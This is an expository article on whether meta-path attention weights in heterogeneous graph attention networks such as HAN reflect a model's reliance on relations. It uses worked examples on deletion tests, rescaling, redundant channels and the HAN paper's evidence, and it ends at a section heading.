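# Do attention weights show which relations a graph neural network relies on?

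## Graphs with several relations and the attention weights that combine them

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for graphs, which consist of nodes and edges that connect pairs of nodes. The model computes a representation of each node, a list of numbers, by repeatedly combining information from the node's neighbours. Many graphs contain several kinds of connection. For example, two films can share an actor, a director or a year of release. Some networks process each kind of connection separately and then add up the results, multiplying each by a learned "attention" weight. *Heterogeneous Graph Attention Network* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2019) introduced the model that set this pattern, known as HAN, and proposed that the higher the weight on a kind of connection, the more important that connection is for the task. Many users of such models have adopted this interpretation.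 Experiments are needed to test whether it is correct, and the answer depends a good deal on what "important" means.

### Nodes, neighbours and layers

Suppose the task is to sort films into action, comedy and drama. Each film is a node with features, which are numbers that describe the film on its own. Wang and colleagues based these features on the words in plot descriptions. A conventional classifier would predict the genre from these features alone. A graph neural network also uses information from related films, which helps if films with the same star or director tend to belong to the same genre.

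The network computes in rounds called layers. In each layer, it computes a message from each neighbour's current representation, aggregates the messages (usually as a sum or an average) and uses the result to update the film's own representation. The initial representations are the features, and the last layer outputs the film's final representation, or embedding, as the textbook chapter *The Graph Neural Network Model* explains. A classifier then turns the embedding into a probability for each genre. Training adjusts the parameters of the whole network until the classifier predicts the right genre for most films whose genre is known.

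With two layers, a film's embedding depends on its neighbours and on their neighbours. With L layers, it depends only on nodes up to L steps away. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) gives this limit for message-passing networks in general.

Experiments on attention often use two standard designs. A graph convolutional network (GCN) averages the features of a node's neighbours with coefficients that depend only on how many edges the nodes have. A graph attention network (GAT) uses learned parameters to compute each coefficient from the features of the node and its neighbour.

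### Heterogeneous graphs and meta-paths

A heterogeneous graph has more than one type of node or edge. For example, the film database IMDB can be represented as a graph with films, actors and directors as nodes, one type of edge for acting in a film and another for directing it. No edge joins two films directly, but a meta-path can relate them. A meta-path is a fixed sequence of node and edge types that defines a composite relation between the nodes at its two ends. Movie-Actor-Movie (MAM) relates films with an actor in common, and Movie-Director-Movie (MDM) relates films by the same director.

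Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with *The Terminator*. Movie-Actor-Movie (MAM) connects it to *Terminator 2* because Arnold Schwarzenegger is in both. Movie-Director-Movie (MDM) connects it to *Terminator 2* and *Titanic* because James Cameron directed all three. A third meta-path, Movie-Year-Movie, connects it to *Birdy*, another film from 1984. A shared actor is presumably a better clue to a film's genre than a shared year.

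Each meta-path yields its own graph, which contains only films and has an edge between two films if at least one path of that type connects them. The network aggregates neighbours in each graph separately. Each of these aggregations is a channel, so the film model with MAM and MDM has two channels and produces two representations of every film.

### Attention at two levels

Attention is a way of computing a weighted average in which the model itself supplies the weights. The network first gives each item a score w, which can be any number. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

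βₚ = exp(wₚ) / (exp(w₁) + exp(w₂) + …)

The weights are all positive and add up to one, so one can rise only if another falls. They depend only on the differences between the scores. If MAM has a score of 1.00 and MDM a score of 0.15, their weights are 0.70 and 0.30. Each weight is relative to the other items in the same softmax, so 0.30 is low when there are two channels and high when there are twenty.

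HAN and its relatives use this device twice. Inside a channel, neighbour weights determine how much each related film contributes. For *The Terminator* in the MDM channel, the network might put 0.5 on the film itself (which counts as its own neighbour), 0.4 on *Terminator 2* and 0.1 on *Titanic*. The papers call this node-level attention. Channel weights then combine the channels, which the papers call semantic-level, meta-path-level or relation-level attention. If zₚ is the representation from channel p, the final representation is

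z = Σₚ βₚ zₚ

or, in the film example, z = 0.70 × z(MAM) + 0.30 × z(MDM). The classifier receives only z. Lv, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Are we really making much progress?*, accordingly describe HAN as a weighted ensemble of graph attention networks, one for each meta-path.

Channel weights are appealing as an explanation because there are few of them, they come with the trained model, and each belongs to a relation whose name people understand. Neighbour weights number in the thousands or millions, so they are harder to summarise.

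### Usefulness, reliance and weight

People use channel weights to answer two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a relation in the data is useful for prediction, such as whether knowing a film's co-actors helps to predict its genre. We can measure usefulness by training a model on that relation and checking how well it does. The second is how much a particular trained model relies on the relation, meaning how far its output would change if the relation were missing or different. To measure reliance, we must keep the model's parameters fixed. The size of the weight is a third quantity, which we can read from the model without any experiment.

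The three can disagree. For example, if we add the year of release to the film example as a third channel, the measurements might come out as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Relation | Genres correct when a model trains on this relation alone | Channel weight in a model with all three | Predictions that change when the relation is deleted from that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared actor | 58% | 0.25 | 9% |
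| Shared director | 55% | 0.30 | 21% |
| Same year | 42% | 0.45 | 3% |

It is consistent that shared actors are the most useful relation, the model relies most on shared directors, and the year has the largest weight. Directors often work with the same cast, so a model with access to both relations can get much of the information in shared actors from shared directors. The year can have a large weight but little effect if, for instance, its channel adds nearly the same vector to every film. A second training run with a different seed, the number that fixes the run's random choices, might produce a model that relies on actors instead, even though both relations are as useful in the data as before.

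Statisticians have made a similar distinction for simpler models. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines "model reliance" for one fixed model as its loss after a variable is replaced with values from an independent copy of the data, so that the variable no longer carries information, divided by its original loss. A ratio of one means no reliance. For linear models, *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) argues that the size of a coefficient is a different measure from model reliance, since the coefficient ignores correlations among the variables. A channel weight multiplies a learned vector rather than a fixed variable, so reading it as a measure of reliance calls for even more caution than reading a regression coefficient that way.

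In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) distinguish explaining a task from explaining a classifier, and note that neither implies the other. Their simplest example is a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. A model that labels every film a drama, for instance, relies on no relation, even if the relations are informative. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the two kinds of explanation converge as the classifier's error becomes small. This result is of little use for the IMDB films, because HAN mislabelled more than 40% of them in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

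### Deletion, retention and other yardsticks

Most tests of an explanation check whether it is faithful, meaning it matches what the model computes. An explanation can be plausible to people without being faithful. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) argues that an explanation should identify the inputs that matter to the model, even if people would have chosen different ones.

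A deletion test removes the supposedly important part of the input and measures how much the output changes. If it changes a lot, the part was necessary. A retention test keeps only that part and removes the rest. If the output stays about the same, the part was sufficient. The usual scores for the two tests are

Fidelity+ = average of (p(full graph) − p(graph without the part))

Fidelity− = average of (p(full graph) − p(the part alone))

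where p is the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted. A good explanation has a high Fidelity+ and a low Fidelity−. Some papers use the change in accuracy in place of the change in probability, and some report 1 − Fidelity− so that higher is better for both.

Suppose the model gives a film a probability of 0.80 for action when it has both relations, 0.76 with directors only and 0.78 with actors only. For actors, Fidelity+ is 0.04 and Fidelity− is 0.02. Actors are sufficient but hardly necessary, and the same is true of directors, because each relation can stand in for the other. Someone who ran only deletion tests might conclude that the model uses neither. With only two relations, deleting one is the same as retaining the other, so the Fidelity+ of actors is the Fidelity− of directors. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) combines necessity and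 sufficiency into one number by taking their harmonic mean, which is low whenever either is low.

Both scores favour large explanations. Zheng and colleagues point out that an "explanation" containing the entire graph gets a perfect result. The 2020 survey therefore recommends comparing explanations at equal sparsity, the share of the input that they leave out. It also includes a random baseline. On BA-2Motifs, an artificial dataset in which each graph contains one of two small planted patterns, randomly chosen parts at a sparsity of 0.7 had a Fidelity+ of 0.49. GNNExplainer, a widely used post-hoc explainer (a method that scores the parts of the input after training), scored 0.50. A large drop after deletion is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large a drop a random deletion would cause.

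The same tests apply to whole relations. *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?* (Jiang, Ali and colleagues, 2026) defines a channel's importance by occlusion, which means blanking out that channel, leaving the others unchanged and measuring the difference in the model's output. The paper also uses gradients, which measure how fast the model's loss changes when the features or the representation in a channel change very slightly. Computing a gradient doesn't require deleting anything, but the effect of a slight change can differ from the effect of removing a relation completely.

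Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value of one part of the input is the change in output from adding that part, averaged over all the orders in which the parts could be added. With two relations, actors and directors, the value for actors is the average of their effect without directors and their effect with directors.

### Why deletion can mislead

A trained model is reliable, at best, on inputs like those it saw in training, and deleting parts of a graph produces inputs unlike them. Zheng and colleagues give the example of MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. The chemical group that accounts for the label has only two edges. A retention test gives the model those two edges alone, and no molecule in the training data looks like that. *GInX-Eval* (2023) shows that explanatory fragments of toxic molecules land closer to the non-toxic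 molecules in the model's internal representation. The model classifies these fragments as non-toxic, so a fragment can fail the test even when it is the right explanation.

To measure this effect, Zheng and colleagues took four datasets with known correct explanations and corrupted them by controlled amounts. Fidelity+ should fall steadily as the corruption grows, giving a rank correlation of −1. Across eight pairings of dataset and model, the correlation was positive in four, meaning the score tended to rise as the explanations got worse. Their remedy is to delete only a random tenth of the explanation's edges at a time, which keeps the graph close to the original. This brought the correlation to about −1 in seven pairings, while the eighth stayed at +1.

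Another remedy is to retrain the model on the reduced graphs, as *GInX-Eval* does. The reduced graphs are then normal inputs, but the retrained model is a different model. Its accuracy measures the usefulness of the remaining data, meaning whether they are enough for the task, but not what the original model relied on.

The word "delete" is also ambiguous. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) distinguish two kinds of removal. One removes the edge from the graph, and the network then recomputes its attention weights over the remaining edges. The other silences the edge's message but keeps all the weights at their old values. They ranked edges by importance under each kind of removal, then scored both rankings under both kinds. In nine of 11 combinations of dataset and model, each ranking got the higher deletion score under the kind of removal that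 had produced it. They consider neither kind the correct one, since the two are used to answer different questions.

Their experiments concern edges, but deleting channels raises the same problem. In the film model, the actor channel has a weight of 0.70 and the director channel has a weight of 0.30. If the actor channel is deleted and the softmax is run again over what remains, the director channel gets a weight of 1 and the classifier receives z(MDM). If the original weights are kept, the classifier receives 0.30 × z(MDM). The two inputs can lead to different probabilities and sometimes to different genres, so a deletion result is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which procedure it used.

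### The three datasets and macro-F1

Most of the experiments use the same three sources of data. The versions in the HAN paper are typical.

| Dataset | Nodes to classify | Classes | Meta-paths | Labelled nodes for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 3,025 research papers | 3 fields of computer science | Paper-Author-Paper, Paper-Subject-Paper | 600 |
| DBLP | 4,057 authors | 4 research areas | Author-Paper-Author, Author-Paper-Conference-Paper-Author, Author-Paper-Term-Paper-Author | 800 |
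| IMDB | 4,780 films | 3 genres | Movie-Actor-Movie, Movie-Director-Movie | 300 |

In DBLP, Wang and colleagues assigned each author a research area based on the conferences to which the author had submitted papers. One of the meta-paths runs through conferences, so its usefulness for predicting the label is almost guaranteed by how the labels were made. A large weight on this path reflects a real connection to the label, but one that is easy to detect.

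The usual measure of accuracy is macro-F1. For a single class, the F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of films labelled "comedy" that are comedies) and recall (the share of comedies that the model labels "comedy"). Macro-F1 is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. If 80 of 100 films are dramas, 10 are comedies and 10 are action films, a model that labels everything a drama is right 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.30, the average of 0.89 for drama and zero for each of the other two classes. Many papers also report micro-F1, which pools all the decisions and equals ordinary accuracy when each node has exactly one label.

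Scores from different papers are often not comparable, even when the datasets have the same name. Lv and colleagues' version of IMDB has five genres and allows a film to have several, while the HAN version has three genres and allows only one per film. Their ACM graph includes the citations between papers, which the HAN version leaves out, and has 547,872 edges, while Jiang and colleagues' ACM graph has 25,922. Jiang and colleagues also use two meta-paths for DBLP, while Wang and colleagues use three. Because channel weights must add up to one, even the weights on the meta-paths they share are not comparable between the two papers.

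## Why a large weight can go with a small effect: a worked example

A model small enough to work out by hand shows how channel weights can differ from reliance. Suppose that all films in the graph are alike, so one calculation covers every film, and that each channel's embedding is a single number. Channel A stands for shared actors and has the embedding z_A = 0.5. Channel B stands for shared directors and has z_B = 4. To score a channel, the model uses a simplified version of HAN's formula:

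w = q × tanh(z)

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and q is a learned parameter. If training gives q = −2.58, we can calculate the remaining values.

| | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding z | 0.5 | 4 |
| tanh(z) | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Score w | −1.19 | −2.58 |
| Weight β | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Contribution β × z | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The output is 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.20. Channel A has four times the weight of channel B, but B supplies two thirds of the output because its embedding is eight times as large.

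The weights can also fail to reflect a change in the model. If z_B doubles to 8, tanh(z_B) stays almost exactly 1, so the weights remain 0.80 and 0.20. But B's contribution doubles to 1.60, and its share of the output rises from 67% to 80%.

The example uses a negative q for convenience, because it favours small embeddings, but trained models also sometimes pair large weights with small vectors. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) examined BERT, a language model that uses softmax attention to combine information from the words of a text. On 992 passages from Wikipedia, BERT put remarkably large weights on the marker that separates two paragraphs, but the vectors it multiplied by those weights were short, so the marker contributed little. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for this marker and −0.06 for ordinary words.

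### Three ways to delete a channel

The measured effect of deleting a channel depends on whether the model keeps its old weights or recomputes them in one of two ways.

| Weights after the deletion | Output without A | Output without B |
|---|---|---|
| The old weights stay in place | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| The model sets the deleted embedding to zero and recomputes both weights | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| The model recomputes the softmax over the remaining channel only | 4.00 | 0.50 |

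In the middle row, the empty channel takes most of the weight because an embedding of zero has a score of zero, which is higher than the score of either real channel. When A is empty, B keeps a weight of only 0.07, and 0.07 × 4 = 0.28. In the last row, the remaining channel gets a weight of 1.

With the old weights, deleting B moves the output by 0.80 and deleting A moves it by 0.40, so B matters twice as much. In the middle row, the changes are nearly equal, at 1.08 and 0.92. In the last row, deleting A moves the output by 2.80 and deleting B moves it by only 0.70. A now looks four times as important as B, in line with the weights, but the change is large because B's weight rises fivefold once A is gone.

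Measuring the effect by whether the label changes gives yet another result. If the classifier labels a film a comedy whenever the output exceeds 0.6, deleting B changes the label under all three procedures, while deleting A changes it only under the second.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) sets a word's vector to zero and leaves the attention weights alone, because removing the word from the input would also change the weights and mix two effects. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) recompute the weights over the remaining items so that the combined vector doesn't shrink towards zero in a way the model never encountered in training. The occlusion test of Jiang and colleagues leaves the inputs to the other channels unchanged, but this doesn't by itself keep the weights the same.

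The original weights are better for measuring what a channel's content adds to the current output, and recomputed weights for predicting what the model would do on a graph without that relation.

### Rescaling

Some models do without the softmax across relations and multiply each relation's message by a free number. The model that Yao and Zhao (2026), in *RACE*, set out to explain is of this kind. In each layer, the message from relation r to node u is

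λᵣ × Σᵥ αᵤᵥ Wᵣ xᵥ

where xᵥ is the current representation of neighbour v, Wᵣ is a matrix of learned parameters, αᵤᵥ is the neighbour weight and λᵣ is the weight on the whole relation. The neighbour weights come from a softmax over scores, and each score depends on the product aᵣ · [Wᵣxᵤ, Wᵣxᵥ], where aᵣ is another set of learned parameters.

Now pick any positive number c, multiply Wᵣ by c, and divide both λᵣ and aᵣ by c. The neighbour scores stay the same, because

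(aᵣ/c) · [cWᵣxᵤ, cWᵣxᵥ] = aᵣ · [Wᵣxᵤ, Wᵣxᵥ]

The neighbour weights therefore stay the same too, and so does the message:

(λᵣ/c) × Σᵥ αᵤᵥ (cWᵣ) xᵥ = λᵣ × Σᵥ αᵤᵥ Wᵣ xᵥ

The two models give identical outputs on every graph. Suppose one relation has λ = 0.6 and another has λ = 0.3. Applying c = 6 to the first lowers its λ to 0.1 and reverses the ranking, but no prediction changes. A negative c also works in this layer, so even the sign of λ is arbitrary. λᵣ alone therefore gives no information about how much the model relies on relation r.

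Mustafa, Bojchevski and Burkholz (2023), in *Are GATs Out of Balance?*, prove a similar invariance for ordinary graph attention networks. They show that if training took infinitely small steps, the gap between the squared sizes of the two groups of parameters would never change. For the relation above, ‖Wᵣ‖² − λᵣ² − ‖aᵣ‖² would keep its starting value, so the final λᵣ would depend partly on the random starting parameters. In real training the gap changes somewhat, as the paper notes. One reason is weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. If the penalty applies equally to Wᵣ, λᵣ and aᵣ, it favours the version of the model in which ‖Wᵣ‖² equals λᵣ² + ‖aᵣ‖². The value of λᵣ is then less arbitrary, but it still depends on the training settings as well as the relation.

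HAN is less prone to this problem. Its channel weights come from a softmax, and it projects all films with the same matrix, whatever the meta-path. Wang and colleagues also use the same scoring parameters for every meta-path to make the scores comparable. Channel A has no matrix of its own, so training cannot enlarge A's embedding and shrink its weight to compensate.

Embeddings in HAN can still differ in length because each is built from an average of projected features. When a channel averages many dissimilar films, their features partly cancel, so the resulting vector tends to be shorter than one from a channel with a few similar films.

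### Redundant and opposing channels

Suppose each embedding has two coordinates, with z_A = (1, 0) and z_B = (1, 3). The classifier reads only the first coordinate, and the scoring formula reads only the second. Whatever the weights are, the classifier receives

β_A × 1 + β_B × 1 = 1

Channel B gets a weight of 0.88 when q = 2 and 0.12 when q = −2. Every prediction is the same in both cases, so the training loss is too. The parameter q therefore stays at its random starting value, unless weight decay pulls it towards zero and the weights towards equality. Two runs with different seeds could give the larger weight to different relations and still make the same prediction for every film.

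Real channels are rarely exact duplicates, but overlapping ones, such as shared actors and shared directors, can still substitute for each other when one is deleted. Serrano and Smith offer a similar explanation for their results with models that classify documents by attending first to words and then to sentences. In 84% to 90% of the documents in each of four datasets, removing the most heavily weighted sentence did not change the predicted label, and neither did removing a random one. They suggest that several sentences in a question about sports, for example, may each be enough to identify the topic.

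The contributions of two heavily weighted channels can also cancel, so that deleting both has no effect even though deleting either one alone has a large effect. Suppose three channels have embeddings of 5, −5 and 1.5 and weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Their contributions are 2, −2 and 0.3, and the output is 0.3. If we delete the first two channels and keep the old weights, the output is still 0.3. If we delete only the first, the output falls to −1.7.

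Jiang and colleagues warn that combining channels can suppress or cancel the contribution of a meta-path that matters within its own channel, so they measure contributions before the model adds the channels together. This shows opposing contributions that are hidden in the sum, but the classifier uses only the sum.

### One weight for every node

HAN averages each channel's score over all nodes before applying the softmax, so every film gets the same channel weights. Suppose A's score is 1.5 higher than B's for 90 films, and B's score is 3 higher than A's for the other 10. The average difference is 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.05 in A's favour. The softmax then gives all 100 films weights of 0.74 for A and 0.26 for B.

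If A's embedding is zero for the 10 films and B's is 4, their output is 0.26 × 4 = 1.04, all of it from B. The weight of 0.74 on A is misleading for these films. An average deletion score can also obscure their reliance on B, since deleting B might change only 10% of the labels.

Other models, such as the one in *FOCAL-Attention for Heterogeneous Multi-Label Prediction* (2026), compute the channel weights separately for each node. In the film example, B would then have a weight of 0.95 for each of the 10 films. But averaging these weights to describe the whole model would again hide this minority. The problem probably arises in practice, since Yao and Zhao found that the relation whose deletion changes a prediction varies by class.

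### A node among its own neighbours

HAN counts a film as its own neighbour, so in the actor channel the film itself might get a neighbour weight of 0.9. The channel would then mostly carry the words in the film's own plot description. A large channel weight would make shared actors look like the source of information that didn't come through any actor. If a film shares no actors with any other film, its actor channel contains only its own features. If it also shares no director with another film, its actor and director channels are identical.

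Wang and colleagues looked at one data-mining paper in the ACM dataset and its neighbours, the papers that share an author with it. The paper also counts as its own neighbour, and it received the highest weight, which they considered reasonable because neighbours usually provide supplementary information. A weight on the Paper-Author-Paper channel is therefore partly a weight on the paper's own keywords.

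Deletion tests have the same ambiguity. Removing the actor edges but keeping the film as its own neighbour leaves the film's features in the channel. Removing the whole channel also removes those features, so the measured effect combines their loss with the loss of the relation.

In *GATE*, Mustafa and Burkholz (2024) use a node's attention weight on itself to gauge how much it draws on its neighbours. A weight of 1 means the node ignores its neighbours, and a weight of 0 means it ignores its own features. They found that standard graph attention networks have trouble reaching 1 even when nodes should ignore their neighbours. In one test on a random graph of 1,000 nodes, each node's features directly encoded its label, so its neighbours' features could only add noise. The networks still mixed them in.

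HAN scores each neighbour with an increasing function of the sum of two terms, one from the receiving film and one from the neighbour. The receiving film's term is the same for all its neighbours, so their ranking depends only on their own terms. Suppose *The Terminator* and *Titanic* are neighbours, each film also counts as its own neighbour, and *The Terminator* has the higher term. Both films then give more weight to *The Terminator* than to *Titanic*, so *Titanic* cannot give most of its weight to itself. HAN computes eight sets of neighbour weights in parallel, and each has this limit. A sizeable weight on neighbours may therefore reflect the limits of the formula rather than any benefit from the relation.

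A node's own features can also bypass the channels. In the model that Yao and Zhao explain, each layer adds a term computed from the node's own representation and not multiplied by any relation weight. If this term contributes 5 to the output in the first example while A and B contribute 0.4 and 0.8, deleting either relation makes little difference. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) describes the same two routes in language models, where a word's own information passes through attention to itself and through a direct connection around the attention step. The surrounding words' measured share of the result was well below one half.

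### Weights that must add up to one

If a model has a single meta-path, its channel weight is 1 by construction, as *FOCAL-Attention for Heterogeneous Multi-Label Prediction* points out. The meta-path could be random noise and the weight would still be 1. With two channels, at least one has a weight of 0.5 or more, even if both are useless.

A channel can even get a large weight because it contributes nothing. Suppose we add a third channel with a zero embedding to the first example. Its score is zero, the highest of the three, so it gets a weight of 0.72. It affects the output only by shrinking the weights of A and B by the same factor, to 0.22 and 0.06, which lowers the output from 1.20 to 0.33.

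The separator marker in BERT may have a similar function. An earlier hypothesis is that BERT attends to the marker when it has nothing useful to collect from the other words. Kobayashi and colleagues think their measurements support this, since the marker receives a lot of weight but adds little information. If a graph neural network does the same with relations, the relation with the largest weight could be the one it uses least.

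### When the weight tracks the effect

Many classifiers compute the score of each class by multiplying the final embedding by a list of coefficients k. With channel weights, that score is

k · z = Σₚ βₚ (k · zₚ)

If we delete channel p and keep the old weights, the score changes by βₚ(k · zₚ). The weights rank the channels correctly if k · zₚ is about equal for all of them. The embeddings must therefore have similar components along k, the direction the classifier uses, which is a stronger condition than having similar lengths. When each channel has one weight for the whole graph, k · zₚ must be about equal across channels for most nodes, not only on average.

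The interpretation also requires the channels to carry distinct information, because otherwise another channel can make up for the loss of one. The node's own features must also not bypass the relations, either by reaching the prediction directly or by being included among the neighbours in a channel. If they do, the ranking may be right but all the effects may be small, or the effects may come from the node's features.

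Weights and effects often partly agree when these conditions roughly hold. Kobayashi and colleagues found that in a typical attention unit of BERT, the standard deviation of vector lengths was 22% of their average, so for ordinary words, a weight several times larger than another usually meant a larger contribution. Serrano and Smith found that, in the vast majority of cases, removing the item with the largest weight changed the output more than removing a random item. The size of the difference was much harder to predict. Even when the two weights differed by 0.4, the two removals often had almost the same effect.

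### Multiplying the weight by the embedding

One correction is to use the weighted embedding βₚzₚ instead of the weight. In the first example this gives 0.40 and 0.80, which match the changes from deletion when the old weights are kept. It also solves the rescaling problem, because the product of λᵣ and the neighbours' combined vectors does not depend on c. For embeddings with many coordinates, Kobayashi and colleagues propose using the norm, or length, of the weighted vector.

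The correction can make a large difference. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tested several measures on sentences in which one word determines the grammar of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the plural "pictures" requires "do". BERT gets nearly all of these right, so a good measure should pick out the decisive word. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores, and the norm did much better than raw weights. But a version of the norm that also covered the direct connection and the rescaling step after attention suggested that BERT barely used the decisive word. Zeroing that word's vector and measuring the effect on the complete layer's output showed that BERT did rely on it.

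In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) raise two other objections to the norm. It ignores direction, and a few unusually large coordinates can dominate it. They instead measure how close each weighted vector is to the total, and give no credit to vectors that are too far away. In the example with contributions of 2, −2 and 0.3, the norm ranks the two opposing channels far above the third, while their measure gives the third all the credit. This matches the result of deleting the opposing pair together, but not of deleting either one alone.

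Neither measure accounts for which coordinates the classifier uses. In this example, the classifier uses only the first coordinate. With z_A = (1, 0), z_B = (1, 3) and equal weights, each channel contributes 0.50 to that coordinate, but the weighted vectors have norms of 0.50 and 1.58, which makes B look about three times as important. When the classifier directly follows the weighted sum, multiplying by its coefficients to get βₚ(k · zₚ) corrects this.

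If there are more layers in between, a gradient can replace the coefficients, but only for small changes. Serrano and Smith ranked items by the gradient of the model's decision with respect to each attention weight, and also by that gradient times the weight. Removing items in either order often changed the label after fewer removals than removing them in order of weight alone. But even the exact product βₚ(k · zₚ) does not account for how the other weights would change after a deletion, and it does not separate what came through the relation from what the node contributed to its own channel.

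## The Heterogeneous Graph Attention Network and the first evidence for reading its weights

HAN computes a prediction from a node's features in a series of steps, and the channel weights appear near the end. We follow a film through these steps, using the formulas and settings that Wang and colleagues report.

### From features to a prediction

HAN first multiplies the features of film i, 1,232 numbers based on the words in its plot description, by a matrix M of learned parameters:

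hᵢ′ = M hᵢ

HAN uses a separate matrix for each type of node to map different kinds of features into the same space. On IMDB, however, both meta-paths start and end at films, and HAN aggregates only the nodes at the ends of a path. It therefore doesn't use actors' own features. Actors only determine which films are neighbours, so the weight on Movie-Actor-Movie (MAM) applies to the plot words of films that share an actor.

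Within each meta-path, HAN then scores every pair of neighbours:

eᵢⱼ = σ(a · [hᵢ′, hⱼ′])

Here σ is a fixed nonlinear function and a is a list of learned parameters specific to the meta-path. A softmax over film i's neighbours, including film i, turns the scores into neighbour weights αᵢⱼ. The weight that *The Terminator* gives to *Titanic* usually differs from the weight that *Titanic* gives to *The Terminator*, partly because each film has different neighbours competing in its softmax. The channel's embedding of film i is

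zᵢ = σ(Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ′)

HAN does this eight times in parallel and joins the outputs into a list of 64 numbers. Wang and colleagues found that the parallel copies made training more stable but improved performance only slightly.

The next formula, equation 7 in the paper, gives each channel p its score:

wₚ = (1/N) Σᵢ q · tanh(W zᵢₚ + b)

N is the number of nodes, zᵢₚ is channel p's embedding of node i, and W, b and q are learned parameters that all channels share. For each film, HAN transforms the channel's embedding and takes the dot product of the result with q, a vector of 128 numbers. The product is large when the transformed embedding points in the same direction as q. The channel's score is the average of these products over all films. A softmax over the scores gives the channel weights βₚ, and a linear classifier predicts each film's genre from the weighted sum of its channel embeddings.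 Training adjusts all the parameters together to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the correct genre.

The loss covers only the labelled films, while the channel score averages over every film in the graph. A film's channel weights therefore depend partly on films it has no connection to. In the earlier example, scores of 1.00 for MAM and 0.15 for Movie-Director-Movie (MDM) gave weights of 0.70 and 0.30. If we double the graph by adding unconnected films with average scores of 0.15 for MAM and 1.00 for MDM, both averages become 0.575 and both weights become 0.50. The outputs for the original films can then change even though their features, their neighbours and the model's parameters stay the same.

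### The claim and the best case for it

Wang and colleagues write that βₚ can be interpreted as the contribution of meta-path p to the task, and that a higher βₚ "obviously" means a more important meta-path. Elsewhere they more cautiously describe the model's interpretability as "potentially good". They don't distinguish between a meta-path that is useful for the task and one that the trained model relies on.

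There is a good argument for their interpretation. The weight directly multiplies the channel's embedding, so with everything else fixed, a channel with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. Training also adjusts the weights to improve the predictions, so they aren't arbitrary. We can work out which way it pushes them. Let dₚ be the rate at which the loss changes as βₚ rises, with the embeddings and the other weights held fixed, and let d̄ be the average of these rates, weighted by the current βs. The rate at which the loss changes with the score wₚ is then

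βₚ (dₚ − d̄)

Suppose channels A and B both have a weight of 0.5, with d_A = −0.5 and d_B = −0.1. More of either channel would lower the loss, but A would lower it faster. The average is −0.3, so the formula gives −0.1 for A's score and +0.1 for B's. Training moves each score in the direction that lowers the loss, so it raises A's score and reduces B's, and A gains weight because it helps more at that moment.

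However, the same formula limits what we can learn from the final weights. If training continues until changing the scores no longer reduces the training loss, dₚ must equal d̄ for every channel. Moving a little weight from one channel to the other then barely changes the loss, whether the weights are 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.1. This assumes that training can change each channel's score independently, and it ignores the penalty on large parameters and HAN's early-stopping rule. The formula doesn't determine whether removing a whole channel at that point would have a large or small effect.

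### Weights and clustering scores

The paper's main evidence is a comparison of each meta-path's channel weight with how well that meta-path performs alone. To measure performance, the paper uses the k-means algorithm to group nodes with similar embeddings, then scores how well the groups match the true classes using normalised mutual information (NMI). NMI ranges from near zero, when the groups are unrelated to the classes, to 100, when they match perfectly.

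On DBLP, the meta-path through conferences, Author-Paper-Conference-Paper-Author (APCPA), received the largest of the three weights and was much more useful than the other two. Wang and colleagues found this reasonable, since data-mining researchers tend to submit to conferences such as KDD and language researchers to those such as ACL. Co-authorship alone was a poor guide to an author's research area. On ACM, Paper-Author-Paper received more weight than Paper-Subject-Paper and scored slightly higher alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that a meta-path's performance and its weight are positively correlated.

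This evidence is encouraging but thin. It consists of five data points, three from one softmax and two from another. Random weights would rank the meta-paths in the right order on both datasets one time in 12. The DBLP result is also the easiest to get, because the labels come from the conferences. ACM is a fairer test because none of its meta-paths runs through conferences, but it has only two, and they perform almost equally well. The paper doesn't compare weights with meta-path performance on IMDB. It also reports one set of weights per dataset and doesn't discuss how much they vary between training runs, whereas *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?* examines the weights from 100 seeds.

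A larger sample would still not show whether the model relies on a relation, because the clustering score measures how useful the relation is. For example, the terms in an author's papers probably carry much of the same information as the conferences that accept them, so a model with access to both could lose the conference information and still classify many authors correctly.

Wang and colleagues do not report deleting channels from the trained DBLP model to test its attention weights. They could have kept the model's parameters fixed, deleted each of the three channels in turn, counted how many authors' predicted areas changed, and compared the counts with the weights. This would have taken little computation.

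"Heterogeneous Graph Attention Network" does use the weights outside HAN, as if they were properties of the data. ESim, an older method for computing embeddings from several meta-paths, cannot learn how much weight to give each path, so the paper gives it HAN's weights. A second classifier then used 20% of the labels to predict classes from ESim's embeddings. Its macro-F1 was 91.64 on DBLP, close to HAN's 92.24, but only 77.32 on ACM, against 89.40 for HAN. On IMDB it was 32.10, the lowest of all the methods compared. The paper doesn't test ESim with any other weights, so these results don't show whether HAN's weights helped or hurt it.

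### The neighbours of paper P831

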